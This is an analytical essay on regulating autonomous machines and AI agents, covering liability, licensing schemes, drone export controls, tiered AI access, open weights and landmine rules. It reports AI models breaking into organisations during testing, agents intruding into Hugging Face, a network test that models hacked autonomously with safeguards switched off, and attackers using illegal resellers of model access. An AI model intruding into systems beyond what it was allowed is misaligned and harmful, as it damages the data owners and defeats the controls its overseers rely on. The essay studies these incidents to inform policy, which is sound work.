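| Employee | The company | The court refuses to treat software as an employee |
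| Dangerous animal | Whoever knew that the program strayed | It had never strayed before |
| Abnormally dangerous activity | Probably nobody | There was little risk of physical harm |
| Liability by autonomy | Mainly the developer | The company had removed a limit on where the program could go |

Negligence is the most likely basis for a claim today. The payroll firm could argue that the company should have given the program a list of permitted servers, and that the developer should have prevented it from running without one. Both precautions are cheap and easy to explain to a jury. In California, neither defendant could argue in its defense that the program had acted autonomously.

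Under the European directive, if an employee of the payroll firm had kept family photographs on the same server, the employee could claim for losing them, provided the program was defective. The firm could not claim for the wage records, even though they were worth far more.

Treating the program as an employee gives the payroll firm the simplest case, since it would not have to prove a defect or work out which company made the mistake. The company that ran the test would pay the $80,000 and could then try to recover it from the developer, but the developer's terms of service may limit its liability to a small sum, such as the price of a year's subscription. If the company that ran the test had no money, the payroll firm would do better to sue the developer directly, since it never accepted those terms and isn't bound by them.

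## Deciding what needs a licence before use

A court can order the company that ran the security test to pay $80,000, but the order is worth nothing if the company has no money. A legislature that expects this problem may want somebody to check the program before anyone runs it. These checks cost money, and much of it is spent on products that would never have hurt anybody.

### When permission works better than payment

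In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) argues that four conditions determine whether liability or advance regulation controls a risk better: who knows more about the risk, whether the people creating it could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue them, and what each system costs to run. Autonomy affects all four, though it doesn't always strengthen the case for a licence.

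Users usually know more about the risks than officials do, which favours liability over licensing. A farmer who steers a spraying drone by hand knows the wind and the neighbour's beehives better than any official does, and he will use that knowledge if he must pay for the bees he kills. When the drone picks its own targets, he no longer knows enough to judge the risk. Reed and colleagues describe the same problem in AI supply chains, where developers know how their models tend to fail, users know how they will use them, and neither knows both. Some risks arise only when several companies' software interacts, so nobody knows about them beforehand. These gaps weaken the case for relying on the farmer's knowledge, but an official knows no more than he does unless a test can reveal the risk.

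Autonomy also makes it easier for a small firm to do more harm than it can pay for. A haulage firm needs about a thousand drivers to run a thousand lorries, and a firm that size usually has a lot to lose, whereas a software firm with five employees can run a thousand copies of an agent.

Autonomy could make a lawsuit more or less likely. Two of the organisations that Anthropic's models entered during testing had not noticed, and victims don't sue over intrusions they haven't noticed. But a machine can record everything it does, and a car's log may explain a crash better than a driver's memory. Much depends on whether the law requires someone to keep the records and hand them over.

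Liability costs little to administer until something goes wrong, whereas a licensing office must examine every applicant. Autonomy makes licensing cheaper in one respect, because one test can cover a million cars that run the same software, while human drivers must be tested individually. The saving shrinks if the developer changes the software every week and the office has to test it each time.

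### A firm that can't pay for the harm

Suppose a firm with $10 million in assets runs an agent that has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 billion in harm. The expected harm is $10 million a year. A precaution that costs $2 million a year would halve the risk, reducing the expected harm to society by $5 million a year.

The firm would save far less, because it can't lose more than the $10 million it owns. Its expected damages are 1% of that, or $100,000, so halving the risk saves it only $50,000, and it won't spend $2 million to do that. Strict liability and punitive damages don't change this, because the firm still can't pay more than it owns. Only a firm with at least $400 million to lose would buy the precaution.

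A licensing authority could require the precaution, but it might be wrong about the risk. If the true chance of disaster is 0.1%, the precaution prevents only $500,000 of expected harm a year, and requiring it wastes $1.5 million a year. Shavell (1984) compares regulation with liability in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*. In the model, regulators set imprecise rules because they know too little about the risk, and liability is too weak because some firms escape lawsuits or can't pay damages. Neither produces the right amount of care on its own, and using both is generally better than using one.

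Compulsory insurance is a compromise between the two. An insurer covering the full $1 billion would have to charge about $10 million a year without the precaution and $5 million with it, so the firm would have good reason to spend the $2 million. Insurance and precaution together would cost it $7 million a year. If the agent earned less than that, the firm would shut it down, which is probably the right result. It would be hard, though, to find an insurer willing to price the risk of software with no accident record.

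### Licensing the car and the company behind it

A licence can cover a machine's design, the organisation that operates it, or a particular use. Britain's scheme for self-driving vehicles combines all three. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, ministers may authorise a vehicle that passes a "self-driving test", which requires that one of its features can drive it safely and legally while nobody controls it or watches the road ready to step in. The authorisation specifies where and in what circumstances the feature may drive, so a car might be allowed to drive itself on motorways but not on city streets.

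Each authorised vehicle must have a company, the "authorised self-driving entity", responsible for keeping it up to the standard. If the vehicle can travel with nobody in charge on board, ministers can also require a licensed operator to detect and deal with problems during the journey. Both companies must be of good repute, competent, and of "good financial standing", which partly addresses the problem of firms that can't pay.

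Autonomy determines whether the scheme applies. A car that needs a watchful driver can't pass the test, however well it steers, so it stays under the ordinary rules.

The evidence will come mainly from how the car behaves. The government's draft safety principles, published for consultation in June 2026 in *Automated vehicles*, would require the car to drive as well as a "careful and competent" person. Assessors would look at how the system controls the car, responds to hazards, obeys traffic rules, interacts with other road users and adapts to road conditions. A planned United Nations regulation, which could take effect in early 2027, would also require a "safety case", a structured argument that the system is safe, with evidence for each claim.

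Testing a car's behaviour is practical because deaths are too rare to count before it goes on sale. But a test of ordinary behaviour can miss an unusual fault. Examiners who checked only that Uber's test car stopped for people at crossings would not have discovered that it could fail to recognise a woman pushing a bicycle across the road away from a crossing.

The government's powers after a car goes on sale are therefore important. Ministers can suspend an authorisation while they investigate a suspected problem, and can withdraw it over a single traffic infraction.

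None of this is operating yet for private cars. The law firm Simmons & Simmons notes in *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* that the government had still not responded to a consultation on how authorisation would work, which closed in March 2026. Separate permits for driverless taxis became available in May, but London's first robotaxi service didn't use them. Its cars run under ordinary private-hire licences, which legally require a human driver, according to *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026).

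### Drones without pilots

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has proposed to stop requiring a pilot's licence for drone flights beyond the operator's sight. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains that such flights now depend largely on case-by-case waivers, which the proposed rule, Part 108, would replace with a standard procedure. Part 108 is not yet law. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 3 December that the final version had been under White House review since 10 July and that Congress had set a deadline of 7 December.

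Under the FAA's proposal, no one on the ground would need a pilot's certificate. In passages quoted by DroneXL (2025), the FAA reasons that the pilot's role shrinks as drones become more autonomous, so responsibility should move from individuals to organisations. Each company would appoint an operations supervisor to be responsible for the safety of all its flights. A flight coordinator would watch the drones only if the manufacturer's instructions require one. The coordinator could tell a drone to change height or direction but could not steer it with a joystick.

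Autonomy influences who needs permission, but how hard that permission is to get depends on the possible damage. The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* describes a permit that the agency could issue promptly for lower-risk work with limited fleets and lighter aircraft. Companies with larger, faster or more numerous drones would need a certificate. The FAA would review their operations thoroughly before issuing one, and they would need a formal safety management system. Manufacturers would test each design against standards agreed by the industry and accepted by the FAA.

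The farmer's spraying drone would probably qualify for a permit, even if it picked its own targets. The farmer would have to keep a record of every flight and report any that caused more than $500 of property damage. Those records would also help a neighbour who wanted to sue.

Pilots and drone operators both object to the proposal. In FLYING's *Pilots Express Concerns With Part 108 Drone Proposal*, pilots' associations complain that the training requirements are too light and the drones' systems for avoiding other aircraft are inadequate. According to DLA Piper (2025), drone operators object to the ban on manual control and to losing their existing waivers without a clear way to carry over good safety records. Their objection to the ban has some merit, because manual control might save a single drone whose software had failed, though it would be of little use to someone watching twenty.

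### Trading programs and the kill switch

The EU's rules for algorithmic trading, which have applied since January 2018 under the MiFID II directive, license the firm and leave it to approve its own programs. They apply when a computer decides details such as the timing, price or size of an order with little or no human involvement. A program that only passes a person's orders to the right exchange is exempt. The rules therefore cover the trading programs described earlier, which decide little even though they do a great deal.

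A firm must tell its regulator that it trades this way, test its programs before using them, and review its systems every year. Someone chosen by senior management must approve each new program or major change. While the programs run, staff must monitor them in real time and be able to cancel all outstanding orders at once, an ability the rules call "kill functionality".

Knight Capital, an American trading firm, shows why it matters that trading software can be stopped quickly. In August 2012, faulty software at the firm sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The orders went out too fast for anyone to review them one by one, but a person with a working kill switch could have stopped most of them.

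A kill switch would be less useful for the security-testing program. The company could stop the program in the middle of a break-in, but it could not recover data that the program had already copied to another computer. The program therefore also needs limits on which computers it can reach.

| Scheme | Who or what needs permission | Main evidence | What autonomy changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK self-driving vehicles | The vehicle, and any operator of cars with nobody in charge | Driving tests and a safety case | Brings the vehicle into the scheme |
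| Proposed US drone rule | The operator, its flying area and the aircraft design | Tests against industry standards, then flight records | Moves duties from the pilot to the company |
| EU algorithmic trading | The firm | The firm's own tests and yearly review | Brings the program under the rules |

### Agents with no fixed task

Each of these machines has one job, so an examiner knows what to test. A general-purpose agent may write reports and also negotiate with suppliers, and good results in one setting are weak evidence of how it will perform in another.

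*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. The first attempt lost money, partly because Claude sold metal cubes below cost. A later version, with better models and a second agent acting as chief executive, did much better at Anthropic. But when the same system ran a machine at the *Wall Street Journal*, it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. An examiner deciding whether to license the system might well have approved it after seeing it only at Anthropic.

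The EU's AI Act tries to solve this by regulating uses. Its definition of an AI system, one that operates with "varying levels of autonomy", covers nearly every agent, but most of its duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. A system is high-risk if its developer intends it as a safety component of certain regulated products, or for sensitive work in one of eight areas, such as education or the courts. Software that decides which students a university admits is therefore high-risk even if a person reads every decision, while the security-testing program probably isn't, even if it runs unattended all night.

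The EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee, override and stop them, with measures suited to each system's level of autonomy as well as its risks and setting. These duties don't apply yet, because in June 2026 EU governments approved a delay until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products. Developers will assess their own compliance for most of the listed uses, so the Act's requirements will often be closer to a signed declaration than a licence.

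Gardhouse and colleagues think the oversight duties are a poor fit for agents, because companies build agents to work largely without people. They also criticise the Act's assumption that a system's risks stay fairly stable after launch. A firm that buys an agent to write reports can use it to rank job applicants the next day. The firm can then count as the developer under the Act, with all the developer's duties, even though it may know very little about how the model works.

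Under separate rules in the Act, makers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce large-scale risks. The Act presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Regulators can also consider a model's autonomy and the tools it can use when they decide whether to add it. These rules put duties on the company that understands the model best, but it still can't foresee every use. Reed and colleagues would therefore keep the main responsibility on the business that uses an agent and add duties for developers and deployers according to what each knows and can prevent.

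### Limiting what an agent can reach

Singapore's approach depends less on predicting the task. In January 2026 its Infocomm Media Development Authority published a *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which advises companies to choose suitable tasks and limit an agent's autonomy, tools and data before deploying it. It also recommends that they decide which steps need a person's approval, test and monitor the agent, and tell users what it can do.

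The framework is voluntary, but a licensing authority could borrow its idea of setting limits first because, as with the narrow certificate described earlier, a limit is easier to check than an agent's general behaviour. A company whose agent could not make payments would apply separately if it later wanted to add that ability. The authority could then approve a bookkeeping agent quickly, but would look more closely at the same model with hacking tools.

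### Registering agents

Some proposals would require registration, which is easier to administer than a test. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue that existing technical systems can confirm an AI agent's identity but can't establish who is legally responsible for it. They propose an independent registry that ties every agent to an identified person or company. Software would check the agent's actions against its legal limits as it worked, and the responsible person could revoke its authority. Businesses would deal only with registered agents.

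This mainly addresses Shavell's third condition, the chance of a lawsuit. If an unfamiliar agent placed a fraudulent order with a shop, the shop's owner could look up whom to sue. Blycha and colleagues also argue that strict liability would discourage companies from using agents unless they had a way like this to manage and insure the risk.

But a registry entry, like a number plate, identifies who is responsible without showing that the agent is safe. Registration also works only where agents have to identify themselves. The agents that broke into Hugging Face exploited weaknesses in its servers, and a rule about which agents to admit does little against agents that break in. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that some participants will stay outside the system, and list testing it in practice among the open questions. Registration would probably be more useful for ordinary commerce, where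 honest companies want to show which agents are theirs, than for preventing attacks.

### Licensing the training of powerful models

Licensing each product or use would come too late for some risks. OpenAI never intended to release the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, so a rule requiring permission only before release would not have covered it.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed earlier intervention in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), though he opposes a general pause. Under his plan, the companies building the most advanced models would have to assess the models' risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their laboratories. The government could block risky training. Companies would also wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

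Shavell's conditions for choosing regulation over liability support much of the case for requiring a licence before use. Even a very large company could not pay for a disaster that killed thousands of people, so the threat of damages is too weak a deterrent. Officials know much less about a new model than the people training it, which makes their judgement unreliable, but evaluators inside the laboratory could reduce that gap. These evaluators would need enough independence to report bad news about the company they worked alongside.

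The power to block training is harder to use well. The official must decide before the model exists, from evidence about smaller or earlier models, so wrongly blocking training and wrongly allowing it are both likely. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) propose in *From Turing to Tomorrow* that Britain create a regulator that would use flexible principles to oversee the most advanced AI development. The regulator could adapt its demands as the evidence changed, but companies would find it harder to know in advance what would satisfy it.

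*AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. Anthropic does have an interest in the plan, because expensive rules can keep out competitors, but a company can profit from a rule that the public also needs. The plan's details are a better test of the charge, which would be much stronger if existing companies chose the evaluators or wrote the tests, or if the rules covered small developers whose models posed little danger.

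### Delay, incumbents and false assurance

Licensing can delay products that would have made people safer. In *Automated vehicles*, the British government argues against requiring self-driving cars to be better than a careful and competent human driver, partly because extra requirements would postpone the expected safety benefits. It also argues that nobody has a measurable definition of the higher standard. Some people who responded to an earlier consultation thought the proposed standard was too low for machines that never get tired.

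The history of Part 108 shows how long permission can take even when a government wants to grant it. The FAA missed a September 2024 deadline for its first draft, then a presidential deadline of February 2026 for the final rule. DroneXL (2026) attributes missing the second deadline to a dispute over who must give way. Under the draft, a crewed aircraft that doesn't broadcast its position would have to yield to a drone in many places. Some of that delay seems worthwhile, because a hasty rule could have put pilots at risk for the convenience of delivery companies.

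A fixed cost also weighs more heavily on small firms. A $5 million licence would take 0.01% of annual revenue from a company that earns $50 billion a year, but half the assets of a firm with $10 million. Exempting small firms would remove this burden, but it would also remove the only effective check on the small firm in the earlier example, which liability could not control. It would be safer to exempt products that can do little damage, whoever makes them, or to subsidise the testing.

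The last danger is that people trust a licence too much. The FAA had certified Boeing's 737 MAX before two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software that could push the nose down by itself acted on a false reading from a single sensor. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing, which later admitted that two of its technical pilots had misled the agency about the software. Airlines and passengers had assumed that someone independent of Boeing understood what the software could do.

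A regulator of AI agents could easily end up in the same position, since most of the expertise is inside the companies it would supervise. A legislature can limit the damage by keeping a company liable even if it complied with every condition of its licence. A developer that knew of a fault its examiners had missed would still have a reason to fix it. American courts already tend to treat compliance with a safety regulation as evidence, but not proof, that a company took reasonable care.

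## Deciding who may obtain the technology

A security-testing program that passes every examination is still dangerous if a criminal can buy it. In the earlier invented example, malicious users caused nearly all the harm. Access rules are meant to keep technology away from such people. For physical goods, these rules are mostly export controls, which rarely mention autonomy. AI companies have recently begun writing their own access rules.

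### How an export control works

An export control starts with a list of goods, software and technical information. Each entry has technical parameters, such as a minimum range, that separate sensitive items from ordinary ones. Governments write the main lists together, so the lists overlap a good deal. About forty countries agree on the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Control Lists*, which cover arms and dual-use goods. A slightly smaller group, the Missile Technology Control Regime, has its own list. The European Commission's *List of dual-use items referred to in Article 3 of this Regulation* (2025) combines the dual-use controls of both groups with controls on chemical, biological and nuclear items. The US Commerce Control List uses many of the same entry numbers as the European list.

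An American manufacturer that wants to sell a drone abroad first checks whether an entry on an export control list covers it. If one does, the reason for the control and the destination determine whether the sale needs a licence, and sales to close allies often qualify for exceptions. A licence can carry conditions, such as a ban on reselling the drone to another country.

The manufacturer must also check the buyer. Steptoe's *Critical Updates to Certain US Export Controls for UAVs* explains that a drone that can be exported to most countries without a licence may still need one if the customer is a foreign military user. The manufacturer should also question an order for 500 crop-spraying drones from a company that owns no farmland.

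### What the lists measure

The strictest category of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) covers drones that can carry 500 kg for 300 km. Another entry covers any drone with a range of 300 km, whatever it carries. The MTCR's *Technical Annex* (2024) requires engineers to calculate range "independently of any external factors", including the limits of the data link. A drone that loses contact with its pilot after 50 km can therefore still count as having a range of 300 km.

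The Wassenaar and EU lists have an entry for smaller civilian drones designed for "controlled flight out of the direct 'natural vision' of the 'operator'". It applies if the drone can stay up for an hour, or for 30 minutes if it can also take off and fly steadily in gusts of 46.3 km/h. The operator is anyone who "initiates or commands" the flight, so the entry treats a drone that someone steers by video the same as one that flies itself.

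The United States now uses a looser limit. In August 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, dropped the wind test and raised the endurance threshold for national security controls from 30 minutes to three hours. Drones with an endurance below three hours and a range below 300 km can now go to most countries without a licence, unless they carry certain sensitive cameras, lasers or navigation equipment. Under the Bureau's *UAV Policy FAQs*, export applications for the largest drones are reviewed case by case, instead of under a policy of denial, if the aircraft flies slower than 800 km/h.

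Autonomy does appear in an entry for drones that spray. The entry covers aircraft with "an autonomous flight control and navigation capability" and an aerosol tank of more than 20 litres. But ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Drone Export Controls to Bolster Defense Industrial Base* notes that a drone can meet the first condition without autonomy if a person can fly it out of sight. If the farmer's drone had a 30-litre tank, the entry would probably cover it whether it followed a set route or chose which weeds to spray. The entry would not cover either version with a 10-litre tank.

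The lists give autonomy more weight for submersibles than for drones. They cover any uncrewed submersible designed for "deciding a course relative to any geographical reference without real-time human assistance", with no minimum range, payload or depth. They also cover submersibles that people control through an acoustic link, so autonomy is not the only way to qualify. The lists may treat submersibles differently because radio hardly travels through seawater. A submersible that goes far from its ship must either find its own way or use an unusual link, which makes autonomy a reasonable sign of how far it can go.

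| Entry | Main thresholds | Role of autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Missile regime, largest drones | 300 km and 500 kg | None |
| Missile regime, long-range drones | 300 km | None |
| Wassenaar and EU, smaller drones | One hour, or 30 minutes with the wind test | None |
| US, smaller drones | Three hours for national security controls | None |
| Missile regime, EU and US, spraying drones | Tank over 20 litres | One of two ways to qualify |
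| Wassenaar, EU and US, uncrewed submersibles | Course-finding without help, an acoustic link, or an optical link over 1,000 m | One of several ways to qualify |

Searching these lists for the word "autonomously" can mislead, because the entry for crewed submersibles uses it to describe a vessel that can work without a support ship, even though people on board steer it.

Relying on range and payload makes sense because they depend mostly on the airframe, engine and fuel, and an inspector can estimate them from the design. A buyer can't add 200 km of range by downloading software, but can often add autonomy that way.

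### Autonomy added after the sale

In Ukraine, pilots steer small attack drones, many built from commercial parts, by watching video from an onboard camera. Jamming often cuts the pilot's link to the drone just before it reaches its target. Several companies therefore sell modules that follow a target the pilot has already chosen, so the drone can finish the flight without the link. In July 2025 one of them, Auterion, announced that it would supply 33,000 guidance kits under a Pentagon contract worth about $50 million, or roughly $1,500 a kit. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the research institute CSIS, estimated that year that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. This is a rough wartime estimate, but even half the improvement would be large.

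A drone with such a module flies about as far and carries about as much as it did before, so its classification under the endurance and range entries does not change, although it has become a much better weapon. The company that exported the airframe may not have known that anyone would add the module.

Governments could instead put the modules on an export control list. Those built for weapons probably come under military export controls already. But a camera drone that follows a cyclist around trees does something similar with ordinary chips, so an entry covering every module that follows a moving object would also cover toys. The Wassenaar list covers kits for turning a crewed aircraft into an uncrewed one, but it has no matching entry for kits that let a drone do more by itself.

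American officials kept stricter controls on drones that carry equipment such as thermal cameras. Steptoe quotes their concern about cheap drones with "high-performance, easily-removable payloads". Such controls can work for a specialised camera, which few factories can make, but they would work much less well for software, which one buyer can copy for a thousand others.

AI models change in a similar way. A language model by itself only produces text. A programmer turns it into an agent by adding software that passes its output to other programs, returns the results to the model and repeats the process until the job is done. Customers can write this software or download it. One customer may therefore use a model as a chatbot while another uses the same model as an agent, and the company that trained it may not know how each customer is using it.

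*UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen attackers use software designed for authorised security tests with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", which sell access to a company's model without its permission. According to the NCSC, the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness, and their tools could do nothing that a typical attacker couldn't already do, but AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. The extra harm seems to have come mainly from how much work the software did alone, which is some evidence for treating autonomy as a danger in its own right. But autonomy is hard to restrict at the point of sale, since these attackers put it together from separate parts.

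### One model with different safeguards

A company that runs a model on its own computers keeps some control after the sale. It can refuse a request, watch for suspicious patterns and close an account. This control lets it offer different customers different versions of the same model.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) describes two products built on the same model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. OpenAI began a similar scheme for security work, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. Individuals verify their identity, companies can apply for access for whole teams, and approved users still may not attack systems without permission.

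Both schemes resemble a pharmacy more than an export office because the supplier sees each request and can check what a customer does as well as who the customer is. Neither scheme is based mainly on autonomy. A member of the public can let Fable work alone for hours on an accounting program, but the safeguards can stop it from helping with even one dangerous step in a chat.

The weak point is the customer's identity, because a hospital may pass every check and then lose its password. The illegal resellers show that there is a market for other people's access. Unlike an exporter, which can't recall a drone, a hosting company can at least close a stolen account once it notices the theft.

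### Open weights

A model's weights are the numbers set during training. A company that publishes them lets anyone run the model on their own computers, where the company can't monitor how it is used or withdraw it. Any safeguard has to be built into the model before release, and users may be able to remove it with further training.

The Chinese company Moonshot tried to deal with this by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it published on 4 November 2026. The Next Web, in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026), reports that this reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%.

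Filtering looks more or less effective depending on how those figures are compared. The filtered model fails 19% of the tests, twice the unfiltered model's 9.5%. But the company gave up only about a sixth of the improvement over the previous model, and an attacker who can easily try again may hardly notice the difference.

Filtering may suit some subjects better than others. *Updates on AISI's work* reports that in October the British AI Security Institute found filtering "effective and selective" for open-weight protein models, although not necessarily durable against further training. Dangerous knowledge in biology may be narrow enough to leave out, whereas hacking depends heavily on ordinary programming, which developers want their models to learn. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute sees hacking ability increasingly emerging as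 a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. That would explain why Moonshot's model remained so good at hacking.

### The December 2026 network tests

On 1 December the institute published the results of its hardest test of AI hacking so far, run on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Unlike its earlier networks, this one had strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the network took five months to design, build and secure, with help from a security firm.

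OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network without human help in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, also working without help, failed every time. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

Progress has been fast. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an easier simulation, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to the AI Security Institute.

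The test conditions favoured the models. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the institute had switched off their cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what an ordinary customer could do. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A 15-hour attack gives real defenders plenty of time to notice something, if they are looking. Twelve successes out of 12 are also consistent with a true success rate as low as 74%, and they concern only one network. Still, no plausible correction would make these results weak.

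### Autonomy, capability or both

OpenAI's definition of a "Critical" hacking risk combines skill with independence. A model can qualify by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems "without human intervention", or by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. The institute believes its results support this rating for both Astra models.

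The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that capability matters more than autonomy. Sol also worked without a person but made no progress, so Astra probably did better because it was more capable. A regulator who restricted models only because they could act alone would have treated Sol and Astra alike.

But the institute did not test Astra with a person approving each step, so the results don't show how much an approval rule would reduce the danger. At the median price, 100 runs would cost $16,800 and take up nobody's time, which suggests that the labour saved by autonomy still matters once a model is skilled enough to succeed.

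Regulators have reason to limit both capability and autonomy, but limits on autonomy are much harder to enforce. Somebody who has downloaded a model's weights can remove a step that requires human approval. Even when the supplier hosts the model, a customer's software can give the approval automatically, and the supplier may not be able to tell that no person was involved. The supplier can more easily limit the number of requests, refuse certain subjects, or stop the model from contacting outside computers through the supplier's own tools. For anything that leaves the supplier's control, such as a drone or a set of weights, regulators have to concentrate on capability and assume that the buyer may make it autonomous.

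### Defenders and researchers

Restrictions on access to AI also affect defenders. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports a warning from the NCSC's Dave Chismon that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. An attacker loses little if an AI agent crashes a server by mistake, but a hospital can't let an agent experiment on the computers that run its wards. An access rule that also delays defenders would widen this gap.

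Vetted access is meant to help defenders, but it suits some better than others. A bank with a security department can fill in the forms and wait for approval, but a rural hospital with two technicians may never apply, and an independent researcher may have no employer to vouch for them. However, the NCSC found that attackers exploit familiar weaknesses, so many organisations would probably gain more from fixing those than from using the strongest hacking model. For them, a generally available model that helps install updates may be enough.

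In 2013 the Wassenaar countries added systems for creating, controlling or delivering "intrusion software" to their export control list, partly to stop companies selling surveillance tools to repressive governments. When the United States proposed its version in 2015, security researchers objected that they might need a licence to tell a foreign colleague about a software flaw. The US government renegotiated the control, and in 2017 the Wassenaar countries exempted disclosing vulnerabilities and responding to attacks. Until then, researchers could not be sure what the law would allow. Rules restricting hacking agents could include the same exemptions from the start.

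### Rival suppliers and enforcement

A control achieves little if the buyer can get the same thing elsewhere. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave "broad foreign availability" as a reason for easing controls on short-endurance drones in January 2026, seven months before its larger change. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025) describes a similar debate over bigger aircraft, in which supporters of looser limits cite foreign competition and others want to keep standards that are widely regarded as effective. The competition argument is strong for a camera drone that a dozen companies make, but weaker for aircraft that can carry half a tonne for 300 km, because far fewer companies can build them.

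Governments are also finding it harder to agree. The research institute SIPRI reports that a Russian veto has blocked several additions to the Wassenaar list, so a growing number of countries and the EU have adopted them separately. That is better than waiting for Russia, but a buyer may be able to order through a country that hasn't adopted them.

The main rivals to closed AI models are open-weight models, which anyone can download for free. The AI Security Institute found in 2026 that two leading open-weight models were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months in 2025. The institute cautions that this doesn't predict whether open models will match the more recent jumps in closed models. If they do keep pace, anyone could download a model as good as GPT-6.2 Astra by about June 2027.

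A six-month delay can still be worthwhile if defenders use it to find and repair weaknesses, but much less so if the restriction keeps the best tools from them. Early access for defenders is therefore the most persuasive reason for a tiered release, even if everybody will have similar tools soon.

### Limiting the model, the tools or the customer

A limit built into the model is hard to get around if the company never releases the weights. But it also makes the model less useful for defence, because the model knows less about attacks. Regulators would also need a way to measure capability. In January 2025 the US government placed export controls on the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, then announced in May that it would rescind them. The calculations used in training are easy to count, but developers keep finding ways to get more capability from fewer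 of them.

Limiting the tools a model can use is more precise than limiting access to the model itself. A developer can offer the same model with or without the ability to run code, contact other computers or keep working overnight. These limits work well when the supplier runs the tools, but poorly when customers can write their own. A ban on software for testing network security would also take it away from the defenders who use it every day, while criminals would keep the copies they already have.

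Suppliers can check customers without weakening the technology for people with a good reason to use it. The checks take time, and they fail when a customer lies or resells access. But they are the only one of these limits that lets a supplier distinguish between two people who ask for the same thing, which is the basic difficulty with dual-use technology.

The developer of the security-testing program could combine all three. It could keep the model on its own computers and sell a basic version to anyone, with attack functions switched off. To switch them on, a customer would have to prove their identity and their control of the network they want to test, for instance by placing a code on each server. The program would not contact any server without a code. A criminal with a stolen credit card could not aim it at a hospital, and the payroll provider would also be safe because nobody had put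 a code on its server.

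## Deciding when a person must control a weapon

Liability, licensing and access rules all let people use an autonomous machine if they pay for the harm it does, pass a test or prove who they are. Some weapons rules instead forbid a machine to attack unless a person decides that it should, whatever other conditions its user meets. The best known is the ban on landmines.

### Who sets off the mine

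A Claymore mine is a curved plastic box on short legs that fires about 700 steel balls in one direction. A soldier can fire it by pressing a switch at the end of a cable, or stretch a tripwire across a path and leave. According to Landmine Monitor's *Claymore Mines* (2002), the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty allows the same mine to be used with the switch but not with the tripwire.

The difference comes from how the treaty defines an anti-personnel mine. The text published by UNMAS, the United Nations mine action service, covers any mine built to be set off by the "presence, proximity or contact of a person". Member states promise never to use, make, stockpile or transfer such mines.

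| Weapon | Who or what sets it off | Under the 1997 treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Claymore with a switch | A soldier | Lawful |
| Claymore with a tripwire | The victim | Banned |
| Buried anti-personnel mine | The victim | Banned |
| Anti-vehicle mine | A vehicle | Lawful |

A soldier who sets off an explosive with a switch can see who is coming and let a child pass, but a tripwire sets it off whoever walks into it. The switch also limits how long the danger lasts, because nobody is left to press it once the soldiers go home. A buried mine that goes off when stepped on can kill a farmer decades after the war.

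These reasons don't amount to an objection to autonomy in general. The treaty allows anti-vehicle mines, which also explode without anyone's approval and can destroy a bus as easily as an army lorry. Governments banned only mines that both trigger themselves and target people.

Governments tried milder rules first. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, regards mines that the victim sets off as "rudimentary autonomous weapons". The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) traces their regulation to 1907, when governments agreed that certain naval mines must become harmless once the user loses control of them. A 1980 agreement restricted landmines, and a 1996 revision added fencing, monitoring and limits on how long some mines could stay active. Most governments soon decided that these rules were not enough for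 anti-personnel mines. Fences and warning signs need someone to maintain them, which is difficult when the front line keeps moving.

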